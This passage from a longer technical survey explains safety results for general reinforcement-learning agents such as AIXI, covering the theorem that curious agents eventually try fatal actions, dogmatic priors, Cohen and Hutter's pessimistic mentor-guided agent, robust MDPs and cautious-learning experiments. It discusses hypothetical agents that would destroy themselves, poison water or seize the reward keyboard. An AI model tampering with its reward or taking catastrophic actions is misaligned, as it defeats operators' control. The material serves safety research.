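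The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose a room contains an unmarked switch, and the agent returns to the room forever but flips the switch only five times. Now consider a second world that is identical to the true one until the sixth flip and gives the maximum reward forever after it. This world is computable if the true one is. The agent never makes the sixth flip, so it has the same experiences in both worlds. In the second world, the optimal value at each visit to the room is 1, but by the No Heaven assumption the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap between the two values never closes, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

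The same argument works for any finite number of flips, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer sequences of actions by induction. It holds however unlikely the agent thinks the second world is, because a strongly optimal agent has to do well in every computable world.

If each attempt causes the event with probability at least p, the chance that n separate attempts all fail to cause it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows. With p = 0.001, the chance of 10,000 attempts without the event is below 1 in 20,000.

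Now let the event be the agent's own destruction. The agent will eventually destroy itself unless it becomes unable to. Cohen and colleagues call this inability incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They note that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. The theorem doesn't depend on a precise definition of destruction, which could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that a particular person, shown the history, would say the agent had destroyed itself.

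The theorem holds for any event, including harm to people. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to poison a city's water supply, it will eventually do so. This is true even if it doesn't want the water poisoned and expects no benefit, as long as it cannot rule out that poisoning the water once more than it has so far leads to endless reward.

Leike and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure". A co-author of the *Curiosity* paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life.

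### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem puts no limit on how long disaster can take to happen. An agent like Inq, with its one-in-10³⁰ expeditions, might not try a fatal ten-step sequence in the time anyone would run it. This is some reassurance about complicated disasters but very little about simple ones, since the agent may try a single fatal action early.

The No Heaven assumption looks mild. People could in principle violate it by promising the agent nearly maximal reward forever and designing the agent to recognise the promise, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically freeze the agent's policy. They add that all the existing asymptotically optimal agents they review try everything even when the assumption fails.

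Accepting slightly suboptimal behaviour doesn't obviously help either. For AIQI with γ = 0.99 and a permitted margin of 0.1, Kim and Lee's theorem allows a rate of random action of up to 1 in 10,000. At that rate, with ten available actions, a fatal sequence of three actions has a chance of at least 10⁻¹⁵ on every occasion. This chance never shrinks, so an agent that keeps getting the opportunity will eventually carry out the sequence.

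A better solution is to make the disaster inaccessible before the agent starts exploring. Parents do something similar when they let children take risks that could break an arm but seldom ones that could break their necks. A chess program can play just as well without being able to destroy itself. This approach is much harder for an agent that has to act widely in the world, and somebody must know which events to make inaccessible.

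Designers can also give the agent a smaller model class. The proof only works if the class includes the world where the sixth flip leads to endless reward, and an agent that can exclude such worlds from the start has no reason to make the flip. But its safety then depends on having excluded the right worlds.

### The dogmatic prior

An agent can also fail by exploring too little. In the earlier example, the agent's prior prevents one action, raising its left arm. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a prior can determine nearly everything AIXI does, even when that prior gives positive weight to every environment in the class.

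Choose any computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the models, and let ν be a world that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The new prior combines them:

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

The weights here add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. After rescaling, ν has a share of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε). As long as the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves the shares unchanged. Departing from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π whenever doing so has an expected value above ε.

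With ε = 0.01, AIXI will keep to a policy π worth 0.02 rather than risk anything else. Leike and Hutter call the prior that causes this a dogmatic prior. In one example, the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows π and does worse than it would by tossing a coin. Only an agent that cares solely about the next reward is immune in this task, because possible later losses don't affect its choices.

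A dogmatic prior could keep the agent on a safe policy π, but the agent is then only as good as π. It also abandons π once its expected future reward falls low enough, which may be a dangerous time to start experimenting.

It is also hard to find a principled reason to exclude dogmatic priors. Each corresponds to some choice of programming language for measuring the length of programs. With ε = 0.01, a program written for the ordinary language needs only about 7 extra bits in the dogmatic one. Leike and Hutter consider accepting only languages that have short interpreters in some reference language, and vice versa, but choosing the reference language raises the same problem.

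The claim that AIXI is the best agent on average also depends on the prior, because the average uses AIXI's own prior. Under a different prior, AIXI can score close to 0, while a policy of doing nothing can score almost as high as any policy can. If the agent has a finite lifetime, there is a prior under which all policies are equally good, and AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

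The standard remedy is more exploration. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for the same purpose. This frees the agent from its prior, but if the added exploration makes the agent asymptotically optimal, the *Curiosity* theorem applies to it. Leike and Hutter themselves observe that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

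### Settling for a weaker benchmark

As Cohen and colleagues say, it is therefore reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when exploration no longer seems worth the risk, even though this means AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. But whether AIXI stops before or after a fatal experiment depends on its prior. To be safe, an agent needs a standard that it can meet without testing every possibility for itself.

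Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent should eventually do at least as well as a mentor. To meet this standard, the agent has to learn what happens when it acts as the mentor would. It can learn this by letting the mentor act, so it never has to try an action that the mentor wouldn't take. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor and meets the standard while asking for help less and less often.

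An experiment compared approximate versions of Mentee, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells gave rewards, and each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps and collected more reward than the mentor did.

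Cohen and colleagues knew of no way to guarantee more than matching a benchmark in general environments without dooming the agent. Mentee's guarantee still leaves a large risk, because only its exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward as AIXI does, and it can fall into a trap that its world-models fail to predict.

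## Planning for the worst plausible world and deferring to a mentor

The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter defined in 2020 has a mentor, as Mentee does, but when it acts for itself it looks for the plan that does best in the worst world it still considers plausible, rather than the plan with the highest average value.

### Choosing by the worst case

The designers set a number β between 0 and 1, the pessimism parameter. After each history h, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top, one at a time, until their weights add up to more than β. The models it has taken are the top set. There are always finitely many of them, even if the model class is infinite, because the weights sum to 1. The agent then follows the policy π that maximises

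the minimum, over all ν in the top set, of V(π, ν, h).

This minimum is the pessimistic value of π. The agent works out the top set and the policy afresh at every step.

Suppose an agent has four world-models and must choose between a familiar action and a novel one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Value of the familiar action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
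| Value of the novel action | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The novel action has an average value of 0.858, so AIXI would take it. With β = 0.95, the top set contains three models, because the first two have a total weight of 0.90 and the third brings it to 0.98. The novel action has a value of 0 in Model 3, so the agent takes the familiar action. With β = 0.85, the top set contains only the first two models. The lowest value of the novel action is then 0.9, so the agent takes it.

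A model's weight affects only whether it is in the top set. Model 3 determines the choice with a weight of 0.08, just as it would with 0.8, while a model outside the set has no influence. If Model 4 predicted the ruin instead, an agent with β = 0.95 would take the novel action and accept a 2 per cent chance of disaster. But the excluded models always have a combined weight below 1 − β. So if models with a combined weight of 0.05 all give a plan a value of 0, at least one of them is in the top set when β = 0.95, however small their individual weights are.

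Setting β extremely close to 1 can make the agent too pessimistic to choose between plans. In a class as large as all computable environments, every action leads to permanent misery in some model. Once enough of these models are in the top set, every plan has a pessimistic value of 0. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

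Cohen and Hutter let the agent choose only among deterministic policies, reasoning that some deterministic policy is always optimal. That is true in a single known world, but it can fail when the agent maximises its worst-case value over several worlds. In the Heaven or Hell problem, with both worlds in the top set, each of the two actions has a pessimistic value of 0, while choosing between them with a fair coin has a pessimistic value of 1/2. An agent that could randomise would therefore flip the coin. For an agent restricted to deterministic policies, every plan has a pessimistic value of 0, so its rules require it to ask the mentor.

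### The satisfied operators and the key

Cohen and Hutter also apply pessimism, informally, to the two hypotheses about reward described earlier. In one model, reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, and in the other it depends on a key on a keyboard. Suppose that ordinary good work is worth 0.8 in both models, and that seizing the keyboard is worth 1 in the key model but 0.05 in the satisfaction model. If both models are in the top set, seizing the keyboard has a pessimistic value of at most 0.05, so the agent keeps working.

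The agent also has no reason to find out which model is true. It could test the key once, then seize the keyboard if the test succeeds and go back to work if it fails. AIXI would find this plan attractive if both models were reasonably likely. But in the satisfaction model, the test annoys the operators and gains nothing, so the plan is worth slightly less than 0.8. The pessimistic agent compares plans by their worst cases, so even a tiny loss is enough to make it reject the plan.

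The argument depends on the top set including the satisfaction model. With the 20-bit difference in length supposed earlier, β may have to be above 0.999999 to include it. An accident could also exclude the model. If somebody leans on the key and sends a reward while the operators are unhappy, a model that ruled this out falls to weight 0. A version that allows for such accidents would keep some weight, but it takes more bits to describe.

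In an Alignment Forum post, Cohen guesses that this kind of good behaviour needs a much lower β than a strong guarantee against catastrophe would. Cohen and Hutter say that people should take the informal argument for worry more seriously than the informal argument for reassurance, and should demand more rigour in the latter.

### When the agent asks

Without a mentor, a pessimistic agent would learn very little. Even if Model 3 in the example is false, an agent that never takes the novel action will never get evidence against it, so the mentor supplies that evidence.

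At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights. A mentor-model is a hypothesis about the mentor's policy. The agent then calculates X, the value of following the sampled mentor-model in the sampled world-model, and Y, the highest pessimistic value of any policy. Finally, it draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It queries the mentor if

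X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

In the example with β = 0.95, Y is 0.6. Suppose the agent is certain that the mentor would take the novel action. If it samples Model 1, X is 0.95, which exceeds Y by 0.35. The agent asks the mentor if Z is smaller than this gap, which happens with probability 0.175. For Models 2 and 4, the gap is 0.3 and the probability is 0.15. If it samples Model 3, X is 0 and it doesn't ask. The overall probability of asking, weighted by the models' probabilities, is about 0.15.

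When the agent asks, the mentor chooses the action. If the mentor takes the novel action and things go well, Model 3 may lose its weight, and the agent can then take the action itself. If the mentor declines, the agent becomes less confident that the mentor would ever take it, and so has less reason to ask next time.

The noise Z is sometimes very small, so the agent has some chance of querying the mentor whenever the mentor has a real advantage. Z is also sometimes larger than 1. Since X can never exceed Y by more than 1, the agent always has some chance of acting for itself while Y is positive. With uniform noise, that chance is at least one half.

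The second condition, Y = 0, applies when every plan ends in complete failure in at least one plausible world. The agent then always defers to the mentor. If the operators sometimes gave a reward of 0, the agent could keep deferring forever, so Cohen and Hutter assume that every actual reward is at least some small positive number. The agent may still think a reward of 0 is possible. Cohen notes that if the operators broke this assumption, only the performance results would fail.

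### Why the most probable models become accurate

The performance results begin with a theorem about prediction, which Cohen and Hutter call Merging of Top Opinions. It measures a model's distance from the truth as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event in the rest of the future. The theorem states that, with probability 1, this distance shrinks to 0 for all the models in the top set together.

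The proof uses an earlier result of Hutter's that either a model's predictions converge to the truth or its weight falls to 0. This isn't enough on its own, because the top set keeps changing, and a false model could enter it, lose its weight and be replaced by another false model, without end. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of all the weights add up to 1, so weight can't keep moving forever to new models further down the list. A finite group of models therefore eventually holds nearly all the weight, and from some time on every member of the top set comes from that group. Every model in the group keeps a positive weight in the limit, so its predictions must converge to the truth. Because the group is finite, there is a time after which all its models predict accurately.

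These predictions cover only what happens under the policy the agent actually follows. But if the agent keeps at least some fixed chance of following another policy over a stretch of steps, the top models' predictions of what would happen under that policy over those steps become accurate too. Queries give the agent such a chance of following the mentor's policy.

### Catching up with the mentor

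Cohen and Hutter then prove that, with probability 1, the value of the pessimistic policy eventually never falls below the mentor's by more than any given positive margin. The theorem requires both the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the agent's hypotheses.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the mentor is better by some fixed margin infinitely often. Each time, the agent might sample the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and then draw a small Z. By the martingale argument described earlier, the weights on the true environment and policy stay above some positive level, so the chance of a query on these occasions also stays above a positive minimum.

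The agent therefore learns to predict accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor for one step and then returned to its own plan. It could have chosen that combination, but it judged its own plan at least as good. The mentor's advantage must therefore come from later steps, so the mentor may still have an advantage one step later, when the agent again has a minimum chance of asking. The same reasoning then rules out the first two steps as the source of the advantage, then the first three, and so on.

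Discounting rules out the mentor's supposed lasting advantage. When γ = 0.99, all rewards more than 230 steps ahead are together worth less than 0.1, so an advantage of 0.1 cannot lie entirely beyond that point.

The probability that the agent queries the mentor therefore tends to 0. Once no pair of hypotheses that retains weight predicts much more reward than the agent can get by itself, X seldom exceeds Y by more than the noise.

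The queries may still never stop. As with exploration, a query probability of 1/t at step t would lead to infinitely many queries, while 1/t² would lead to fewer than two on average over the agent's lifetime. Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows either. In a comment on Cohen's post, Rohin Shah summarised the result as finitely many queries, which is a stronger claim than Cohen and Hutter proved.

### A mentor who flips coins

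An agent that only imitated its mentor could also be expected to reach the mentor's level, so the case for pessimism depends partly on the pessimistic agent doing better than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give a small example in which it does. The mentor chooses between two actions, heads and tails, by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so the mentor's value is 3/4.

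Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, whatever β is. The reason is that an agent starting from a tails step can't reach 3/4 by alternating between the two actions. Its value would be

1/2 + 1/2 · γ/(1 + γ),

which is always a little less than 3/4, because the higher reward always comes one step late and loses some of its value to discounting. To keep up with the mentor, the agent must choose heads more than half the time.

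The proof guarantees only a tiny excess, about 0.07 percentage points for γ = 0.99, although an agent that has learned what both actions do would be expected to choose heads nearly always. Cohen and Hutter had asked whether the agent becomes indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. The example shows that it does not, because anyone who watches long enough can tell the agent's choices from fair coin flips.

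Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument for complicated tasks. If the evidence makes a pattern more than 99 per cent certain, an agent with β = 0.99 should roughly act as if the pattern is real. So the agent will outdo a human mentor to the extent that people miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. They think, with some hesitation, that people miss such patterns very often. This seems right for tasks with a lot of data, but it is less clear for the rare situations where caution matters most, because few patterns there reach 99 per cent certainty.

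### Matching the mentor from inside Hell

All of these results describe limits, and none bounds how long the agent takes to approach them. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 0.1, the mentor's true policy has a weight of 0.2, and the mentor's advantage is 0.1. With uniform noise, the proof guarantees a query probability of only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001 per step. If the advantage takes 230 steps to appear, the agent might need to query the mentor 230 times in a row, and the guaranteed chance of that is 1 in 10⁶⁹⁰. The theorem guarantees nothing faster, although the real chance may be much higher and the mentor could act alone for a long initial period.

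Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds, but they knew of none for agents in general environments, except bounds on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy. A later section covers newer work that obtains finite bounds under stronger assumptions.

Plaut and colleagues object to the theorem's benchmark. The theorem compares the value of the pessimistic policy, V(πᵝ, μ, h), with that of the mentor's policy, V(πᵐ, μ, h), and both start from the agent's own history h. If the agent has driven a robot off a quay at step 10, the theorem compares it with a mentor who takes over the robot at the bottom of the harbour. Neither can achieve anything from there, so the agent counts as matching its mentor. Plaut and colleagues group this guarantee with asymptotic optimality, which has the same weakness.

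The objection is correct, and the range of β also supports it, since the theorem holds for every value strictly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, the top set usually contains only the most probable model, and the agent plans as if that model were true. This agent is hardly cautious, yet it eventually matches its mentor in the theorem's sense. The theorem shows that pessimism doesn't stop the agent from becoming competent. For safety, Cohen and Hutter rely on a separate guarantee that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before.

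That guarantee needs a high β, and Cohen admits that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it was safe. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and it is probably less likely to surpass a human. Shah compares pessimism with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. He doubts that either method can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. The agent's query probability tends to 0 for every β below 1, so it does eventually take over from its mentor, but if this takes a trillion steps, the agent is no more useful to its operators than one that always asks.

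### Robust planning with a finite number of states

Engineers were planning for the worst case in Markov decision processes well before this. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* addresses the problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people usually have to estimate from limited data. It replaces each estimated distribution with a set of distributions close to it in KL divergence. The controller then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost when an opponent, "nature", picks the worst member of each set. This takes hardly more computation than ordinary planning.

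Keeping the computation small depends on a property called rectangularity. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it as requiring the set of possible transition rules to split into separate sets, one for each state or one for each state-action pair. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that, in the version with pairs, the worst probabilities for one action can be chosen independently of those for the others.

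*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of what this leaves out. From a starting state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. If p is unknown but the same for both actions, a value that is bad for one is good for the other, so choosing by coin flip reaches the good state half the time. If p can differ between the actions, in the worst case both lead to the bad state, and every policy earns zero reward.

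Cohen and Hutter's definition keeps such connections because it takes the minimum over whole world-models, each of which is one consistent account of the world. But the algorithm in their appendix, which approximates the agent, takes the minimum again at each step of the plan. Suppose a robot must cross two bridges. In one model, the first bridge fails with probability 0.1 and the second is sound. In the other, the first is sound and the second fails with probability 0.1. The robot has a 0.9 chance of getting across in either model, but the algorithm calculates 0.81 because it uses the worse model for each bridge. It is therefore more pessimistic than the definition. It is also too slow to be practical. To plan within a margin of 0.01 when γ = 0.99, it has to consider every possible history for the next 459 steps, and with only two actions, two observations and two rewards there are more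 than 10⁴¹⁴ of them.

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) presents the finite-state method closest to the top set. It samples from a Bayesian posterior over the transition probabilities and uses the samples to find the smallest set around their average that is likely enough to contain the true probabilities. With an informative prior, such sets can be much less conservative than ones based on general statistical inequalities. The chosen probability level plays much the same role as β. But the hypotheses in this method all share the same states and differ only in their transition probabilities, while the models in Cohen and Hutter's class can differ in any computable way, including in what kinds of failure are possible.

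### The optimist's mirror image

The optimistic agent in Sunehag and Hutter's *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015) directly inspired the pessimistic agent. The optimistic agent considers a finite set of environments and chooses the policy with the highest value in any of them. Cohen and Hutter replaced the maximum over environments with a minimum, and the arbitrary finite set with the most probable models.

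Sunehag and Hutter compare three options whose returns the agent knows only within a range. The first returns between 0 and 0.3, the second between 0.7 and 0.8, and the third between 0.2 and 0.85. An optimist picks the third because it might return 0.85, while a pessimist picks the second because it returns at least 0.7. Neither would pick the first, whose best case is worse than the second's worst case. Some agents with phases of pure exploration would still prefer the first to the second because they know less about it.

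Both attitudes depart from the standard account of rational choice, in which an agent has one probability for each outcome and accepts a bet if the expected gain is positive. Sunehag and Hutter's optimist has a set of probabilities and accepts a bet if any of them makes the expected gain positive. They remark that exchanging acceptance and rejection in their axioms gives a rational pessimist, which accepts a bet only if all of them make it positive. If the probabilities of rain in the set range from 0.4 to 0.6, the optimist will take either side of an even-odds bet on rain, and the pessimist will take neither.

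The two attitudes also differ in which mistakes they correct. An optimistic agent that overestimates an action takes it, gets less reward than it expected and corrects its estimate. A pessimistic agent avoids actions it underestimates, so its own actions don't correct the mistake. Sunehag and Hutter chose optimism because an agent that must learn from its own actions has to take some risks. Cohen and Hutter can use pessimism because a mentor takes those risks for the agent.

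Sunehag and Hutter also suggest combining pessimism with optimism. A pessimist would first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment in the class, and an optimist would then choose among the rest. In the Heaven or Hell problem this rules out both actions, so they conclude that the agent would have to consider both after all. Cohen and Hutter's agent would ask its mentor in this case, which helps only if the mentor knows which action leads to Heaven.

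### A pessimist that runs on a computer

Cohen suggests making a practical version by training an adversary. Given the agent's plan, the adversary would search for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the plan would do badly. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) built a working but less general system. Their agent is uncertain only about rewards and knows how its actions change the state of its world.

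One method first trains many neural networks to predict rewards from the same data, with different random starting points. The networks give similar predictions for familiar situations and tend to differ for unfamiliar ones, so together they serve as a rough posterior. An algorithm called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation then repeatedly draws N of the networks, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on the average of those k. The agent plans for the average case when k = N, and comes close to planning for the worst case when k = 1 and N is large.

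Here a model's weight affects how often it influences the decision, rather than only whether it is considered. In the earlier four-model example, 20 random draws would include Model 3 about 81 per cent of the time. The worst of the 20 values for the novel action would average about 0.17, so a 1-of-20 agent would take the familiar action, worth 0.6.

The first experiment uses 60,000 images of handwritten digits. For each image, the agent can name one of the ten digits, which earns a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or take an eleventh action that always earns 0.25. The eleventh action represents asking for help, though the agent is not told this. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. An ordinary agent that relies on a single network asks for help with less than 2 per cent of the clothing pictures, because it nearly always expects a high reward from one of the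 ten digit actions.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks and ran 100 rounds. When the 1-of-20 agent planned for one picture at a time, it asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothing and 68 per cent of the letters. The letters it did not ask about were those that look like digits, such as o, s and z. When it had to find a single policy that did well across all the pictures together, it asked for help with only 29 per cent of the clothing, and the agents asked for help with between 3 and 6 per cent of the letters. A network that is very pessimistic about one picture may not be pessimistic about the others, so it is less likely to be among the worst overall. On ordinary digits, every agent was at least 96.9 per cent accurate and asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time.

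The agent has to learn that asking for help is safe. In the earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain that training tends to favour networks with small weights, so all of them come to predict the same reward for the eleventh action, asking for help, however strange the picture. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used only 1 per cent of the digits, the networks had too little data to learn that this reward is constant, and planning for the worst case no longer made the agent cautious. With 10 per cent of the digits, planning for the worst case had an even stronger effect than with all of them.

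In a second task, no action was always safe. Choosing digit a gave a reward of a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong. A random guess has an average reward of −0.1 whichever digit is chosen, but wrong guesses of higher digits carry larger penalties. When shown clothing, the more pessimistic agents chose lower digits. A third task added a help action that gave 1/20 when a signal showed that help was available and −11/9 otherwise. The pessimistic agents used it much more than the others did when help was available, and never when it wasn't.

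The last task was a simple driving game with a two-lane road and speeds from 0 to 3. The car gained 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost 2 for each space off the road. If it hit an obstacle, it lost points equal to twice its speed. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and in the test they appeared on it. The agents that planned for the average case almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The more pessimistic ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, and at lower speeds. Some of their networks had generalised from crashes beside the road to crashes on it, and planning for the worst case gave those networks more influence.

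The driving game is small enough that the program can store a separate choice for every state and calculate exactly which networks are worst for a policy. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest approximations that might extend the method to larger problems. It is harder to add uncertainty about what actions do, which is the main danger for Cohen and Hutter's agent. The algorithm would then apparently have to search through policies that depend on the entire history, and these quickly become too complex to handle.

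## The guarantee against causing unprecedented events

An agent can match a mentor's performance from its current position and still get into a dangerous one, so Cohen and Hutter prove a separate theorem about safety. It covers events that have never happened in the agent's lifetime, even if the designers cannot specify them.

### Events and precedents

An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action. E happens at step t if the history up to and including the action at step t is in E. An event is unprecedented if it has not yet happened.

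In a chemical plant, E might contain every history whose last action opened valve 7 while valve 3 was open. It might also contain histories whose danger nobody would notice at the time, such as those where somebody has just pumped in a liquid that will eat through the tank over ten years. Each history ends in an action, so we can always tell whether the agent or the mentor made E happen. In his Alignment Forum post, Cohen suggests "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an event that makes the theorem particularly interesting.

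Cohen and Hutter call their result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. The failure it bounds is that E has never happened and then an action chosen by the agent itself makes it happen. Over the agent's whole life, the probability of this failure is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here 1 − β is the share of posterior weight that the agent may ignore when it picks its top set of world-models, and w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c_E is the prior weight of one particular false model, in which E is ruinous, divided by w(μ). Since c_E is above 0 and doesn't depend on β, the designers can make the bound as small as they like by moving β towards 1.

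Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, his doctoral thesis, describes the result as without precedent in the literature.

### Kept safe by a false model

The false model, μ_E, is identical to the true environment until E happens, after which it predicts a reward of 0 forever. It predicts this even though opening valve 7 in the real plant may be harmless or even very profitable.

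As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E have assigned the same probability to everything the agent has seen, so their weights stay in the same ratio:

w(μ_E | h) = c_E · w(μ | h).

The agent can become less worried about μ_E only by losing confidence in the true environment, μ. But with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of μ stays above δ · w(μ) throughout the agent's life, so the weight of μ_E stays above c_E · δ · w(μ) until E happens.

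Suppose w(μ) = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and c_E = 1/1,024. The lower bound on the true model's weight is 0.005, and the lower bound on μ_E's weight is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. The models outside the top set have a combined weight below 1 − β. If 1 − β is no greater than the lower bound for μ_E, none of them can have as much weight as μ_E, so μ_E must be in the top set. Setting 1 − β equal to c_E · δ · w(μ) and solving for δ gives the bound in the theorem.

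The agent does not cause E while μ_E is in the top set. Any plan whose next action causes E then has a pessimistic value of 0. If some other plan is worth more than 0 in every top model, the agent follows such a plan. Otherwise, the best pessimistic value is 0, and the agent's rules require it to hand the step to the mentor.

The argument works only if the reward in μ_E is the lowest possible. If μ_E predicted a reward of 0.3 forever instead of 0, the agent might cause E whenever it valued its other plans below 0.3.

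The proof also shows that the guarantee can cover many events at once, which the theorem doesn't state. The guarantee can fail only if the weight of the truth drops below its floor, and this condition is the same for every event. In the example, there is therefore a 99 per cent chance that the agent simultaneously respects every precedent with a c_E of at least 1/1,024. The designers don't have to list the dangers or divide the 1 per cent chance of failure among them.

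### Which events the model class can express

The guarantee fails if μ_E is not in the model class. For example, a robot's world-models might all treat its present square on a grid as the whole state of the world. None of them can predict that reward stops after the robot has visited square 3 and later square 7, because that requires a memory of square 3. The robot's pessimism therefore cannot take this possibility into account.

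So if the class contains a model ν, it must also contain the version of ν in which reward stops once E happens, for every event E the theorem is meant to cover. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by defining the class through limits on computation, using a set of functions F to limit running time and another set G to limit memory. A world-model is in the class if some program can produce its first t observations and rewards in less than f(t) units of time, for some f in F, and within a similar limit on memory from G.

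The theorem covers an event if a program can test whether a history of t steps belongs to it in time f(t)/t. The time is divided by t because the program for μ_E simulates μ and also tests at every step whether E has just happened. For example, if the class allows a total time proportional to t³, each of the t tests may take time proportional to t². F must also be closed under addition, so that the total time for the simulation and the tests stays within the limit.

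If F contains all polynomials, the division makes no difference, and the theorem covers every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time, with no limit on memory. The theorem also requires the true environment to be in the class. Designers who set the limits too low to save computation may exclude it, and the theorem would then not apply.

Cohen and Hutter note that any class with the closure property would work. They prefer complexity classes because people may know something about how hard a bad outcome is to recognise, even when they can't define it. In his post, Cohen goes further, writing that people need to know only an upper bound on the outcome's computational complexity. With that bound they can pick a model class and be sure that some safe β exists, but to find the value of β they would also need lower bounds on c_E and w(μ).

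### How close to 1 is close enough?

Under the program prior, c_E depends on how much longer the program gets when it includes instructions for recognising E and cutting off the reward. Each extra bit halves c_E, so an event that takes 10 extra bits has a c_E of about 2⁻¹⁰. Cohen says in his post that β has to be higher for less simple events. For a tolerated failure probability of 1 per cent, the largest permissible values of 1 − β are roughly as follows:

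| Extra bits to describe E | w(μ) = 0.01 | w(μ) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

The right-hand column shows what the designers gain if an initial mentor-led period, as described earlier, raises the true environment's posterior weight to one half. Because designers have this option, Cohen and Hutter consider the factor w(μ) less of a problem than it appears. Ebtekar and Cohen, whose later agent has a safety bound that does not include this factor, still consider it a weakness of the 2020 result.

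But c_E seems to be the bigger problem. Experience led by the mentor raises w(μ) but doesn't change c_E, since μ and μ_E give the same predictions for everything that happens until the mentor causes E. Raising w(μ) from 0.01 to 0.5 relaxes the requirement on β by a factor of 50, but five or six more bits in the description of E cancel that gain.

Ten bits is also very little, since computers commonly use eight to store one letter. The weights of all models add up to 1, which limits how many events can have a large c_E. When the truth has a weight of 0.5, at most 1,024 events can have a c_E of 2⁻¹⁰ or more, counting events that would first happen at the same moments as one. To respect the precedents people care about, an agent would presumably need a far smaller 1 − β than the top row of the table allows.

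The program for μ_E can reuse parts of the program for μ. If μ already has a variable that tracks whether the plant is intact, the extra instructions only have to point to it. But pointing to one place in a billion-bit program takes about 30 bits, which alone brings 1 − β down to around 5 × 10⁻¹² when the truth has a weight of 0.5.

Cohen and Hutter observe that people may trust a mentor not to cause certain failures by accident simply because those failures are so complicated, even if the mentor wouldn't recognise them coming. But the agent's own guarantee is weakest for complicated failures, because they tend to have long descriptions and therefore the smallest c_E.

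### Two corollaries

The theorem can be used to limit the agent to actions the mentor might take. Let E contain every history whose last action has probability 0 under the mentor's policy. The mentor never causes this event, so if the agent is never the first to cause it, it never happens. The probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take therefore approaches 1 as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter call this corollary "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". It requires that a program can determine, within the limits of the class, whether the mentor's probability for an action is 0.

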